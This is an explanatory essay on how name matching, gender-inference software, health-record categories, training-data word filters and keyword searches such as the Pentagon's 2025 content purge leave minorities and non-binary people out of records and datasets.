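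*Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (Moslemi, Balamurugan and Milani, 2024) measured how many true pairs eight blocking methods kept for "minority" and "majority" groups. In the worst case, a method kept 85% of the majority's pairs and 67% of the minority's, but the minority in that case was Microsoft products in two online shops. Other groups included printers, dance music and beers with "red" in the name.

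One of their seven collections does include information about people. It contains pairs of records for academic papers from two databases, and the minority group is papers with a woman's name among the authors. Every method kept at least 99.6% of that group's pairs, slightly more than it kept of the others. This is little reassurance about personal records, because a paper's title identifies it even if the author's name has changed.

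Moslemi and colleagues also showed that an 18-point gap after blocking stayed at 18 points when a perfect matching program handled the remaining pairs. This is true almost by definition, but it means a developer who tests only the matching program can miss the problem.

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), which tested ways of finding companies that belong to the same corporate family, suggests what could happen after a complete change of name. When two related companies' names shared no significant word, every blocking method missed the connection 93.2% of the time. A program that blocks on surnames will probably never compare River's old and new entries, but one that blocks on date of birth, which is usually on file for people, still can.

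### Georgia's "exact match" rule

In a well-documented case, name matching kept people in the US state of Georgia off the active voter list. In October 2018, a month before an election for governor, the Associated Press reported that the state was holding about 53,000 voter registrations. Brian Kemp, who oversaw elections as secretary of state, was also running for governor.

In *Georgia Coalition for the People's Agenda, Inc. v. Kemp* (2018), the federal district court in Atlanta described how Georgia checked voter registration applications. County officials typed each application into a state database, which compared it with files from the state's driver services department or the federal Social Security Administration. If the information did not match exactly, the application became "pending" and the county had to write to the applicant, who then had 26 months to prove their identity.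 If they did not, the county rejected the application and they had to start again.

According to Facing South's *Georgians who land on Kemp's 'pending voter' list can still cast ballots* (2018), an application could fail because of two transposed letters, an added or missing hyphen or apostrophe, an extra space, or "Tom" in place of "Thomas". County staff had retyped the form, so the applicant might not have made the error.

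The court put the number of people flagged at about 51,111. The state had flagged about 3,141 of them as non-citizens, often for reasons that had nothing to do with names. A driver's licence file may still list someone as a foreigner after they become a citizen, because nobody has to update it. That leaves about 48,000 people with other discrepancies. The secretary of state's office told 11Alive, an Atlanta television station, that failed checks generally involved a name or a date of birth. The office gave no breakdown, so 48,000 is an upper limit on the number of people held up because of their names.

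The 48,000 people with "pending" status could still vote. Under an official bulletin of 23 October 2018, counties were to give them a regular ballot if they showed photo identification, such as a driver's licence, a passport or a public college's student card. A poll worker only had to confirm that the voter and the applicant were the same person, and the voter's status would then change to active. The court repeated these instructions to reduce confusion, but did not rule on whether they were sufficient.

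The safeguards did not help everyone. In an Associated Press report republished by KTLA, an applicant with the surname Appling-Nunez said she had never seen a notice of any problem. Mother Jones reported in *Despite Brian Kemp's Promises, Some of the Voters He Suspended* that some pending voters said poll workers had turned them away. These accounts don't show how often the safeguards failed.

The Associated Press found that nearly 70% of the people whose voter registrations were on hold were Black, compared with about 32% of Georgia's population. If applicants had the same racial makeup as the state, a Black applicant would have been about five times as likely as other applicants to be put on hold. But applicants are not a random sample of the state, so the true ratio could be quite different.

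The racial gap also doesn't prove that the rule was harder on Black people's names. In a news report quoted on the Election Law Blog, Kemp's office denied intentional voter suppression and blamed careless registration drives by liberal groups. If those drives collected more handwritten forms from Black applicants, errors in filling in or retyping them could produce the gap even if all names were equally easy to match. The published figures can't separate the two explanations, but they do show that an apparently neutral rule held up far more Black applicants than white ones.

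Georgia's officials also emphasised how few people the rule affected. They said that less than 1% of the 5.6 million forms processed between January 2014 and August 2018 were pending, according to GPB, the state's public broadcaster. A rule that affects few people overall can still affect one racial group much more than another.

**How much a mismatch proves.** Applicants in Georgia gave a driver's licence number or part of a social security number, which already pointed to a particular file, so the state was not searching millions of files for a similar name. Suppose that number alone gave a 50% chance that the file was the applicant's. If the date of birth also matched, the scoring formula and figures used earlier would give a 98% chance that it was the same person, even if both names differed. A missing hyphen is therefore very weak evidence that an applicant is someone else, but an exact-match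 rule treats it as decisive until the applicant proves otherwise.

Georgia used to cancel mismatched applications automatically. According to GPB, it stopped under a legal settlement that let people remain pending indefinitely, and a 2017 law then added the 26-month deadline. On 2 November 2018 the court granted emergency relief only to people flagged as non-citizens, because the request covered only them. Around the 2020 election, ProPublica's *Nearly 47,000 Voter Registrations Still Flagged Under Georgia's "Exact Match" Law* reported that affected voters could still vote if they showed valid identification. The state won a broader lawsuit that also challenged exact match, *Fair Fight Action, Inc. v. Raffensperger* (2022).

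### Immigrants and patients missing from health data

Missed matches can also leave people out of the linked records that researchers use to study health. Nobody loses treatment as a direct result, but the illnesses and deaths of the people left out may not be counted.

Chiu, Lebenbaum and colleagues (2016) described one such linkage in Ontario, Canada. They tried to link 3.1 million immigration records from 1985 to 2012 to the register of people eligible for public health care, using names, sex and dates of birth. They linked 86.4% of all the records, but only 78.0% of the records of people born in East Asia. If they had linked these records as often as everyone else's, the data would have included about 60,000 more of them.

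Chiu and colleagues think common surnames such as Lee, Li and Kim are the likely cause, and that a single wrong letter affects matching more when the surname is short. They also used NYSIIS, a sound code designed for anglicised names. These explanations fit the scoring theory, but they did not test it. Other figures in the study suggest that names are not the only cause. The linkage rate was also low for people born in North America (80.2%) and Western Europe (81.8%), and high for those from the Caribbean (92.6%) and South Asia (88.1%).

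Some of the unlinked people may never have joined the health register, perhaps because they soon moved elsewhere. The researchers had no records of emigration, so they could not tell a missed match from a person who had left. They recommended that studies of the affected groups adjust statistically for the missing people.

Hospital data from England are a useful comparison because the official linkage method did not use names. It used sex, date of birth, postcode, National Health Service number and a local hospital number. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) applied it to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, for which they had more reliable information about which admissions belonged to the same child. The method missed 4.1% of the true matches. After allowing for age, deprivation and other factors, the odds of having at least one missed match were 3.6 times as high for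 Black children as for white children, and 1.35 times as high for Asian children.

Missing or changed numbers and postcodes contributed to those differences, but names can't have. So a lower linkage rate for an ethnic group is not, by itself, evidence of faulty name matching, even in a system that uses names.

*Data Linkage*, a 2010 review, also found lower linkage rates for minority groups in seven of the 14 studies it identified that compared rates by ethnicity or race. Five found no difference. The explanations included missing social security numbers and hospitals that kept less complete data. In one Australian study, though, the records of mothers born in Australia were harder to link, because more of them used private hospitals that did not record their full names.

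In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used version of the Fellegi–Sunter method against 62,000 hand-reviewed pairs of Indiana records. An accuracy score that counts both missed and false matches ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across racial groups and datasets. Much of the variation was between datasets. Black, white and Asian patients all had lower scores in newborn screening records than in the state's general health records. Accuracy was also lower where information was missing.

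Barboi and colleagues suggest that hyphenated and non-English names may add to the problem, but they did not measure the effect of names separately. They also counted a pair of records in a racial group only if both listed the same race. This leaves out patients whose race is missing or inconsistent, and those patients' other details may well be unreliable too.

The evidence is stronger for people who change their names. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors*, a test of a method for linking health records, found that men were more likely than women to be matched correctly. The researchers attribute this mainly to women changing their surnames, often at marriage, and could see these changes in the data. Of the people the method failed to link correctly, 64.7% had completely different surnames in the two records.

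People recorded with gender X or an unknown gender were also harder to link. Missing information leaves the program with one less field to compare, and the researchers add that X is associated with changes of recorded gender and with systems that accept only M or F. Someone like River could therefore lose points on first name, surname and sex at once. A program can avoid much of this by storing and checking former names, but then River's deadname, the name xe no longer uses, has to stay in the file.

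### A list that leaves out rare names

Matching can also fail because the name isn't on the list. In April 2026 the US Census Bureau released tables from the 2020 census that show the racial make-up of people with each of 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names. Researchers use such tables to estimate the race of people in files that don't record it, for example to check whether lenders or election officials treat groups equally.

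The tables included only names that occurred at least 100 times. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) compared them with voter files from Florida and North Carolina and found that this rule disproportionately excluded names common in communities of immigrant origin. About 12% of the voters had surnames that were not in the tables. Hispanic people made up 10% of the voters whose surnames were listed, but 28% of those who had a listed first name and an unlisted surname.

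The census included these people in its population total, but a researcher who drops everyone with an unlisted surname will study too few Hispanic voters. Keeping people with unlisted surnames leaves the researcher with less information for estimating their race. First names help considerably, but for groups other than Hispanic voters, estimates were still substantially worse when the surname was missing from the tables.

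## What happens when software recognises only two genders?

Software can read every name and pronoun correctly and still leave a group out of its results. Suppose a database lists River Lindqvist, a non-binary scientist, and credits xem with all ten press mentions, but its required gender field accepts only "male" or "female". River has an entry, but anyone who uses the database to count non-binary scientists will find none, however many it contains.

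Statistical correction can't recover the number of non-binary people. If a file contains only men and women, a researcher who knows how often the program mistakes men for women, and women for men, can correct both totals. If the file also includes non-binary people, the researcher has three unknown numbers and only two totals to work them out from. A file that the program labels as 5,000 men and 5,000 women could include no non-binary people or several hundred.

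### Guessing gender from a face

Automatic gender recognition is software that labels people in photographs or videos as men or women, usually from their faces. Developers have proposed using it to target advertisements and control access to toilets. In 2019, some ticket machines in Berlin used it to give women a discount for International Women's Day, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*.

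*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined how researchers treated gender in 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Of these papers, 94.8% treated gender as having only two categories, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as visible in the body. Most of the rest did not discuss what gender is. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a picture tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", but did not consider that the person might be a trans woman.

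Keyes also found 12 papers that used gender recognition as a research tool, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned trans people or the limits of a two-category label. One paper cited the software's average confidence, 95%, as a sign of its reliability, but that figure measures how well a face fits one of the two categories, and a non-binary person's face can fit one of them very well. Another paper checked the labels against words such as "mother" and "husband" in Twitter profiles and found that the software had correctly identified 82% of the women and 86% of the men.

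Keyes argues that this leads to erasure, because researchers who rely on the software will misclassify many trans people and can't study non-binary communities at all. When the result for someone is unclear, researchers also have an incentive to delete that person from the data. Keyes expects the two categories to spread to other decisions. An architect who installs gender recognition at toilet doors has little reason to include a toilet for everyone, because the software would serve no purpose there. These are predictions, since Keyes analysed papers and did not test the software on photographs of trans people, but called for someone to do so.

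Keyes argues that errors which fall mainly on one group amount to discrimination, even if a developer might tolerate them because trans people are a small part of the population and all software makes mistakes. Keyes adds that trans people already meet the same failure in many other systems. Researchers have tried adding trans people to the training photographs, but Keyes finds this inadequate because their systems still sorted everyone into fixed categories and relied on the assumption that appearance reveals gender. In Keyes's view, people know their own gender, and software that assigns it without asking them is wrong in principle, however accurate it becomes.

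That principle seems strongest when the software acts on an individual. A trans woman whom the Berlin machines classified as a man would have paid more than other women. The principle applies less clearly to research on how strangers treat people. An economist studying whether employers favour applicants who look male needs to know how employers see the applicants, which may not be how the applicants see themselves.

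### Guessing gender from a name

Most lists of people come without photographs, so researchers more often guess gender from first names. A program looks up each name in reference data, such as birth records, a census or social media profiles, and finds what share of the people with that name are women. It returns the more common gender, with that gender's share as a measure of confidence.

If 77% of people called Leslie in the reference data are women and a program labels every Leslie a woman, a study with 1,000 Leslies will count 1,000 women and no men, when the true figures are probably close to 770 and 230. Adding up the probabilities instead of the labels would give roughly the right totals, but only if the Leslies in the study resemble those in the reference data, which they often don't. *Impact of gender on the formation and outcome of formal mentoring relationships*, which covers the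 life sciences, notes that Robin is typically a man's name in the United Kingdom but not in the United States. The researchers therefore looked up each name in the country where the person worked.

Neither method would find a non-binary Leslie. If the reference data came from forms with only two gender boxes, every non-binary Leslie was recorded as a man or a woman before the program ran.

In 2020, The Verge reported that Genderify, a service that guessed gender from names, rated "Meghan Smith" as about 60% likely to be female but "Dr. Meghan Smith" as about 76% likely to be male. After widespread criticism, the service shut down within days. The tools that researchers normally use make far fewer mistakes on average.

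The average error rate, however, hides large differences between groups. For *What's in a Name?*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) surveyed 19,924 authors of social science articles, who stated their own gender, race and other characteristics. The survey was meant for a study of who publishes what, which couldn't rely on names because they don't reveal sexuality, disability or class background. The researchers then compared the answers with software's guesses. The most popular tool, genderize.io, got the gender of 4.6% of the respondents wrong. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, Chinese women 43% of the time, and non-binary people every time.

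Software can misclassify every member of a small group and still have a low overall error rate. If 1% of the authors in a study are non-binary, misclassifying all of them adds only one percentage point to that rate.

The difference in error rates between men and women affects the studies these tools are meant to support. Suppose a field has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a program mislabels 2% of the men and 7% of the women, the ratio that Lockhart and colleagues found. The program will count 950 women and 1,050 men, so a field with equal numbers will appear to have a small shortage of women.

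Writing Chinese names in Roman letters removes much of their information about gender, while Spanish names keep a good deal of theirs. A name that reveals little about gender can still indicate ethnicity. When Lockhart and colleagues tested software that guesses race or ethnicity from names, it misclassified Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean people less than 10% of the time, but Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African people between 55% and 80% of the time. They think these tools are approaching the limit of what more reference data or better models can achieve, since a name shared by people of different genders can't identify anyone's gender.

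### Leaving out the uncertain names

Researchers often try to avoid mislabelling people by discarding names below a minimum level of confidence, but this leaves people out of the study instead. A minimum of 80% excludes every Leslie in the example.

Services that infer gender from names can leave many people out. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, a 2018 test of five services, found that three could leave less than 25% of names unlabelled and label more than 98% of the rest correctly. For a list of 1,000 people, that could mean nearly 250 people with no label and about 15 with the wrong one.

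Software that infers gender from names leaves some groups unlabelled more often than others. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* compared three services on an international set of names and found that confidence thresholds disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries. The thresholds reduced mistakes among the remaining names but increased the total number of people whom the services mislabelled or failed to label. According to the paper, this can distort estimates of the gap between men and women.

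*Inferring gender from first names* used a database of cancer research authors, 18.1% of whom had no established gender. Hyphenated Asian names made up 43.8% of that group and 3.8% of the authors whose gender was known. A study limited to authors whose gender was known would provide little information about women in Korean or Taiwanese medicine.

The mentoring study also excluded people whose names were not clearly associated with one gender. It then adjusted its cut-offs so that the expected errors for men and women balanced. This makes the comparison between men and women fairer, but the excluded people are still missing from the study.

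### Why researchers guess, and what else they can do

Publication databases rarely record gender, so researchers must estimate it to find out how many scientific papers women write. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* compares the options. Asking people is the most valid method but, according to the paper, infeasible for a dataset of that size. Employers and immigration authorities hold relevant records, but researchers can't freely share them or consistently link them to publications. Names are already in the database, so a program can process every record in the same way.

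This is a serious argument, because counting women is a way to detect that a record leaves them out. A researcher who stopped guessing gender to avoid erasing non-binary people might lose that evidence. The argument still doesn't justify all the claims in many studies. A program can estimate how many authors have names that usually belong to women, but it can't establish how any author identifies, and its failure to find non-binary authors is no evidence that there are none.

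*Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora*, a critique by researchers who had used name-based methods themselves, complains that studies typically don't even discuss how a binary definition of gender excludes people. It adds that when a name isn't enough, some projects search the web for the author's picture and run face recognition on it, which introduces that technology's errors too.

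Lockhart and colleagues advise researchers who use the method to draw on what they know about the particular population, rely on totals more than on labels for individuals, and refuse to guess where the purpose doesn't justify it. They don't recommend abandoning the method altogether.

Keyes wants designers to first ask whether they need gender at all. An advertiser looking for people interested in cars, for example, can target that interest directly. Researchers who do need gender can ask people, or use what people have written about themselves, such as the pronouns in a profile or the word "enby", an informal term for a non-binary person. Profiles cover only people who choose to disclose their gender, though, and pronouns alone don't establish a person's gender. A program that searches profiles for pronouns must also be able to recognise ones such as "xe".

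A survey of a random sample can estimate how many authors are non-binary. Suppose a database lists 100,000 authors, and a researcher asks a random 2,000 of them their gender. If 1% of all the authors are non-binary and everyone replies, the survey should find about 20 non-binary people, which would put the true share between roughly 0.6% and 1.4%. That is imprecise, and in practice many people won't answer, but it is still much better than an estimate of zero. The same survey would show how often the program that guesses gender from names was wrong about the men and women.

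### Two options in a health record

The categories on an official form can remove a group from a government register, even if the system guesses nothing. England's National Health Service (NHS) is a well-documented example. Its national database, the Spine, lets hospitals and other services see key information from the records of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors patients register with.

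According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *'The computer won't do that'* (2024), the Spine had only two gender options, male and female, and NHS systems rigidly tied patients' titles and pronouns to them. The institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, spoke to GPs, other NHS staff and software companies, but interviewed only six transgender and non-binary adults. It describes its findings as indicative, not representative.

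One of the six was Cameron, a trans man who did not want the people he lived with to know he was trans. He had changed his name without difficulty but kept receiving letters addressed to "Ms". When he complained, his GP told him "the computer won't do that". Cameron eventually had his gender marker changed. His letters are now addressed to "Mr", but his childhood vaccination records are gone.

He lost them because of how the NHS changed the marker. It issued a new NHS number and a new record, with no link to the old ones, and left the GP practice to copy the medical history across. The practice was also supposed to remove every reference to the patient's previous gender, which one GP called "almost impossible". GPs described similar problems with the records of adopted children, who also get new numbers.

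To a researcher who follows patients over many years, this process makes one person look like two. One patient's history stops, and another patient appears with no past. Record linkage produces the same error when it misses a match, but here the rules separate the records deliberately to protect the patient's privacy.

A changed marker can also affect medical care. NHS software treated the marker as the patient's sex at birth, so a trans man registered as male might not get an invitation to cervical screening even if he needed it. The institute warns that trans and non-binary people could eventually disappear from health data altogether, but it did not try to measure this harm.

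Official guidance allows more than Cameron's GP did. *Gender reassignment*, a page from PCSE, which handles patient registrations for GP practices, says that a title need not match the gender marker and that adults can change the marker while keeping their number. Adults can also register as "indeterminate", which appears in the central demographic database as "Not specified". The rules may have changed since the interviews, or practices may not have known them. One GP told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they offered non-binary patients the "indeterminate" option, but the institute understood that such entries did not carry over to the Spine.

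A change still usually leads to a new number, and PCSE tells practices to warn patients that they could lose old records, miss screening or lose their place on a waiting list. A patient who changes back gets a third number.

"Not specified" avoids calling River a man or a woman, but it doesn't identify River as non-binary. Patients may choose it for other reasons, so counting the entries would not tell the NHS how many non-binary patients it has.

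### What had changed by 2026

In March 2025, the government stopped changes to the gender markers and NHS numbers of patients under 18. NHS England's *Sullivan review* (2025), a letter to health professionals, attributes the decision to a review by the sociologist Alice Sullivan, which had found a serious safeguarding risk. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that her review had recommended ending these changes for patients of all ages, because missing information on biological sex can hinder care and invitations to screening.

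Sullivan and the Ada Lovelace Institute agree on part of the problem. Both object to a system in which changing one field can lose medically important information. The institute wants records to hold gender identity as well as sex characteristics, so that patients don't have to choose between accurate care and respectful treatment. (Whether health services should record either one is a separate dispute.)

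In April 2026, the NHS's *Core Information Standard* (2026), which specifies what information health and care records should contain, replaced its "sex" and "gender" items with several separate ones. The Welsh Government (2025) had set out a similar model a few months earlier.

| Item | England's standard | Welsh model |
|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth | Mandatory | Exactly one entry |
| Gender identity | Only if the patient wants it and a clinician agrees | Any number of entries, or none |
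| Pronouns | Only if the patient wants them and a clinician agrees | One entry or none |
| Administrative gender | Read-only copy of the existing central field | One entry or none |
| Legal sex | Not among the new items | One entry or none |

Under either model, a record could state River's sex at birth, describe xem as non-binary and list xe/xem as xyr pronouns, without any entry having to stand in for another. This removes the contradiction that Cameron faced, at least in theory.

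The gender identity field in England's patient records doesn't produce a reliable count of non-binary patients. If it is blank, the patient may not have wanted an entry, nobody may have asked, or a clinician may have decided that an entry was inappropriate. The number of patients recorded as "non-binary" would therefore be a minimum. A developer of health software told the Ada Lovelace Institute that several large NHS systems could already record gender identity, but staff felt uncomfortable asking about it and often left it out.

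The old central field also remains. The guidance for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, updated in July 2026, calls it a "legacy" item that NHS England is reviewing and will replace. Software that relies on the central database could therefore keep using the old categories for some time. In January 2026, a health minister told Parliament that officials were still developing common standards across government for data on sex and gender identity (Merron, 2026, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*).

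Separate fields also create a risk, because anyone who sees that River's sex at birth differs from xyr gender identity can infer that River is trans or non-binary. The NHS guidance acknowledges this and tells software developers to seek advice on who should have access to the data.

TransActual's *NHS England is quietly changing how it records patient data* (2026) objects that the NHS is putting sex observed at birth ahead of other medically relevant information and did not consult the patients affected. The standard does add fields for gender identity and pronouns, though only sex at birth is mandatory. TransActual's medical point is stronger, because a doctor can't tell from sex at birth whether a patient who may have had surgery now needs cervical or prostate screening. Laboratories also use sex to interpret kidney tests, and the health software developer said that affirmed gender may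 be the better choice after 6 to 12 months of hormone treatment. To handle these cases correctly, a system would need to record organs and treatments, which can't be inferred from sex at birth or gender identity.

### Is the law or the software responsible?

Some registers build the two categories into the number that identifies a person. In Scotland, the ninth digit of a patient's health number shows whether the patient is male or female. A French social security number begins with 1 for a man and 2 for a woman, so a person who legally changes sex needs a new number. Every office that files records under the old number then has to link them to the new one. If an office fails to do this, the person can lose their history, much as Cameron did.

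Improving the software cannot fix the problem when an official rule sets the gender categories. The American legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman argues more generally in *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* (2023) that the law also produces the erasure of trans, non-binary and intersex people, which critics of technology usually trace to how engineers design systems. Laws require agencies to collect gender data, and official forms offer only two options. Agencies then share the answers between databases under formal agreements and buy automated systems that depend on them. At each stage, the rules favour efficiency over inclusion.

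Waldman's argument is about the United States, but events in England partly support it. UK law doesn't recognise non-binary genders, so official documents offer only "male" and "female". The 2025 decision on patients under 18 was made by a minister's direction, and it also changed what their records could include "with immediate effect", without any new software.

The law doesn't explain everything that happened to the institute's interviewees. Alex, a trans woman who had worked as an IT consultant in hospitals, found that she could have the title "Mx" but not "Ms" unless she also changed her gender marker. But PCSE's guidance allows a patient registered as male to use "Miss". Alex blamed a programmer's decision: "Someone had to write some code to exclude that as an option."

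## How do filters and generated text leave out queer and gender-diverse people?

Developers usually filter web pages before training a language model on them. The simplest filter discards any page that contains a word on a list of forbidden words, whatever the word means there. A list that includes "sex" removes pornography, but also a leaflet on cervical screening that mentions a trans man's sex at birth. A group can therefore disappear from the training text even if the software would have handled all the group's names and pronouns correctly.

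### The word list behind C4

The best-documented case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of English text from an April 2019 copy of the web. Developers used it to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of the time. The word list used to filter C4 was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities as people typed.

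Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These were 8% of the pages but held 21% of the text, and on average they were more than three times as long as the pages that remained.

A filter that removes any page containing a listed word would be most likely to remove the longest, most detailed articles about a group, because a long page has more chances to contain such a word. Suppose harmless writing about sexual orientation contains a listed word once in every 2,000 words on average, and other writing once in every 50,000. The filter would remove 18% of the 400-word pages about sexual orientation and 63% of the 2,000-word ones, compared with about 1% and 4% of pages on other subjects.

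Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care.

They also searched for 22 kinds of identity words. For each kind, they compared how often pages containing the words were removed with how often they would be if the words were unrelated to removal. Words for sexual orientation (lesbian, gay, bisexual, homosexual and heterosexual) were more strongly associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. This measure ranks the words but doesn't give the share of pages about gay people that C4 lost. The audit reports removal rates only for dialects. The list removed 42% of the pages that a program classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of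 those it classified as white-aligned English.

The affected words included "heterosexual", so the list seems to have penalised sexuality as a subject and not only queer people. (*Queer* is an umbrella term for people who are not heterosexual or whose gender differs from the one recorded at birth.) The effect on queer people is still greater, because most writing about straight people never mentions their orientation, while an article about same-sex marriage is likely to contain a listed word in its headline.

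A developer would want to remove many of the pages that the word list filtered out. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The others presumably included much pornography. If a developer drops the list without replacing it, the model will learn the word "lesbian" partly from pornography, but keeping the list also removes discussions of marriage law. Dodge and colleagues recommend against word lists because whether a page is offensive depends on context and on who is speaking.

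They also expected models trained on the filtered text to work less well for the groups it left out, but did not test this. The filtering did have a smaller effect on T5's tokenizer, which took its vocabulary from the filtered text and so splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

### Blocking whole websites

Some later collections block websites instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an adult-content filter based on a list of about 3.7 million web addresses, the kind schools use to control internet access. With this filter, a news page that contains the word "sex" can stay in the collection.

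But people and programs still have to decide which sites to list. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) used the same public list and added any site where the share of pages with banned expressions passed a low threshold. The developers preferred to block too many sites rather than too few, and they acknowledge that many of the blocked sites were harmless. If a queer magazine runs a sex-advice column, a rule like this could remove every page of the magazine, including those that a word list would have kept.

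Neither paper measured what happened to text about queer people. C4's figures are now out of date, and nobody has published comparable ones for the filters used for the leading models of 2026. There is some indirect evidence that queer language gets through filtering. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) tested whether four models could pick out original Urban Dictionary sentences containing queer slang from slightly altered copies. The results suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had memorised between 57% and 62% of the sentences, and two Llama models between 11% and 17%. Qwen3 showed no sign of memorising any but defined the slang about as well as the others, so memorisation is a poor guide to what a model has learned.

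### The Pentagon's keyword search

In 2025 the US Department of Defense used a list of words to deliberately remove material from its own public websites. Its memo *Digital Content Refresh* (2025), dated 26 February, required all parts of the department to remove by 5 March any articles, photographs and videos that "promote Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion (DEI)". They had to archive whatever they removed. If they could not clear a social media account in time, they had to hide everything it had posted during the Biden administration until they could review it. The department's accompanying announcement, *Pentagon Releases Digital Content Refresh Memorandum*, named "gender ideology" among the subjects to remove.

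Officials told the Associated Press that a program searched the Pentagon's websites for dozens of words, including "gay", "bias" and "female" (*The Pentagon's DEI purge*, MPR News, 2025). Wherever it found one, it added "DEI" to the item's web address, which marked the item for removal. The officials called this artificial intelligence, although an ordinary text search could do the same. Staff went through social media by hand.

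The Associated Press obtained a database of more than 26,000 images that the Pentagon had flagged, and US officials confirmed that it was genuine. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) reports that some images were apparently flagged only because their files contained the word "gay". These included pictures of service members with that surname and of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. They also included several photographs of a dredging project in California, apparently because an engineer in them was named Gay. A Pentagon official quoted by The Public's Radio attributed the flagging of the Enola Gay to search terms such as "gender" and "gay".

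Flagging an image did not always mean deleting it. The table combines the two Associated Press reports.

| Subject | What the department did | Position on 22 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enola Gay | Flagged images and removed some | At least two images still missing |
| People surnamed Gay | Flagged photographs | Removal not confirmed |
| Fish survey that recorded "gender" | Flagged a photograph | Removal not confirmed |
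| Jackie Robinson, baseball player and veteran | Removed material | Restored |
| Navajo Code Talkers | Removed pages | Some restored |
| Tuskegee Airmen, the first Black US military pilots | Flagged photographs and removed pages | Some pages still missing |
| Jeannie Leavitt, first female US fighter pilot | Flagged a photograph and removed a story | Restoration not reported |

Gizmodo's *Here Are Some Images the Pentagon Thought Were Too ‘Woke’* also noted that a picture of the Enola Gay was gone from its old place on an Air Force website. On 7 March, however, the Defense Department had insisted on social media that "We are NOT removing images of the Enola Gay". Two weeks later its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that "AI tools and other software" had led staff to take down some important content by mistake. The department's *Defense Department Reassesses Archived Content* confirmed that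 staff had archived material they should have left alone and were reviewing it.

The total number of deletions is uncertain. Officials told the Associated Press that tens of thousands of posts had been deleted, most of them permanently. This seems to conflict with the order to archive everything, but each unit was responsible for its own copies, and many staff just took screenshots. On 25 March the American Homefront Project (2025), a public radio project on military life, reported that nobody could say how many pages had been restored.

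Flagging the pictures of the Enola Gay and of fish biologists was an error by the department's own standard. Such errors are common when a program searches for words without considering their meaning. To build their collection of slang, Denitto and Savoldi searched Urban Dictionary for 118 queer terms and found 3,184 sentences. In 58% of them, the term meant something else, as "bear", "tea" and "drag" often do.

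Most of the removals, however, were not caused by chance matches in spelling. Copp and colleagues found that the great majority of the flagged images concerned women and minorities, including military milestones. The policy was vague about which of these to keep, and some officials understood that even historic firsts had to be removed if they were firsts for someone's race or gender. Staff who were unsure removed the item because commanders could lose their jobs over a post that stayed up. One official wondered whether some units were deleting too much on purpose, to make the policy look absurd.

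A more accurate program would have spared the Enola Gay, but it could also have found articles about gay service members that contained none of the listed words. Better recognition reduces erasure only if the people using it want the group to stay in the record. The mistaken deletions are also weak examples of erasure as Liu and colleagues use the word. Removing the story of the first female fighter pilot repeats a history of excluding women, but deleting a photograph of an engineer named Gay repeats no history of excluding people with that surname.

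Other records also include text from these sites. C4 contained 58,394 pages from US military web addresses. A similar collection made after the removals may include less about women and minorities in the armed forces, but no one has measured whether it does.

### What models write about queer people

A model trained on plenty of text about queer people can still write about them in a limited way. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, call a representation narrow when a marginalised group appears in a small range of stories while other people appear in the full range of human experience. They describe a related problem, discursive othering, in which a model keeps bringing up a group's identity where it is irrelevant.

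Ghosal and colleagues' main example is a conversation about holiday plans. Google's Gemma 3 wrote about a small gathering with ageing parents when playing a cisgender man (one who is not transgender), and about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend" when playing a gay man. Neither answer is objectionable by itself, but the researchers wanted to know whether models routinely gave answers like the second.

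The researchers tested four open models in five settings: housing, medical appointments, work, recommendation letters and everyday conversation. Each prompt described someone with a queer identity ("trans woman"), an explicitly non-queer identity ("straight man") or neither ("man"). Each model wrote 18,600 texts per setting, and the researchers removed the identity terms before analysing the texts.

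The researchers first trained a simple program to guess from a text's vocabulary which kind of prompt had produced it. The program correctly identified texts about queer people more often than texts about either of the other two groups in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and setting. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 in medical appointments and Qwen3.5 in recommendation letters. The size of the difference varied between models.

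Vocabulary can give a text away for trivial reasons, so the researchers also compared topics. Software grouped the texts by subject and calculated what share of each group's texts fell under each topic. If *P* and *Q* are the shares for two groups and *M* is the average of the two, the topic divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

where Σ means adding up over all the topics. The result is 0 if the groups have identical shares and, with this base of logarithm, 1 if they have no topic in common. Suppose 30% of the workplace stories about queer employees concern discrimination and the rest concern ordinary work, while the split for other employees is 5% and 95%. The divergence is then about 0.09.

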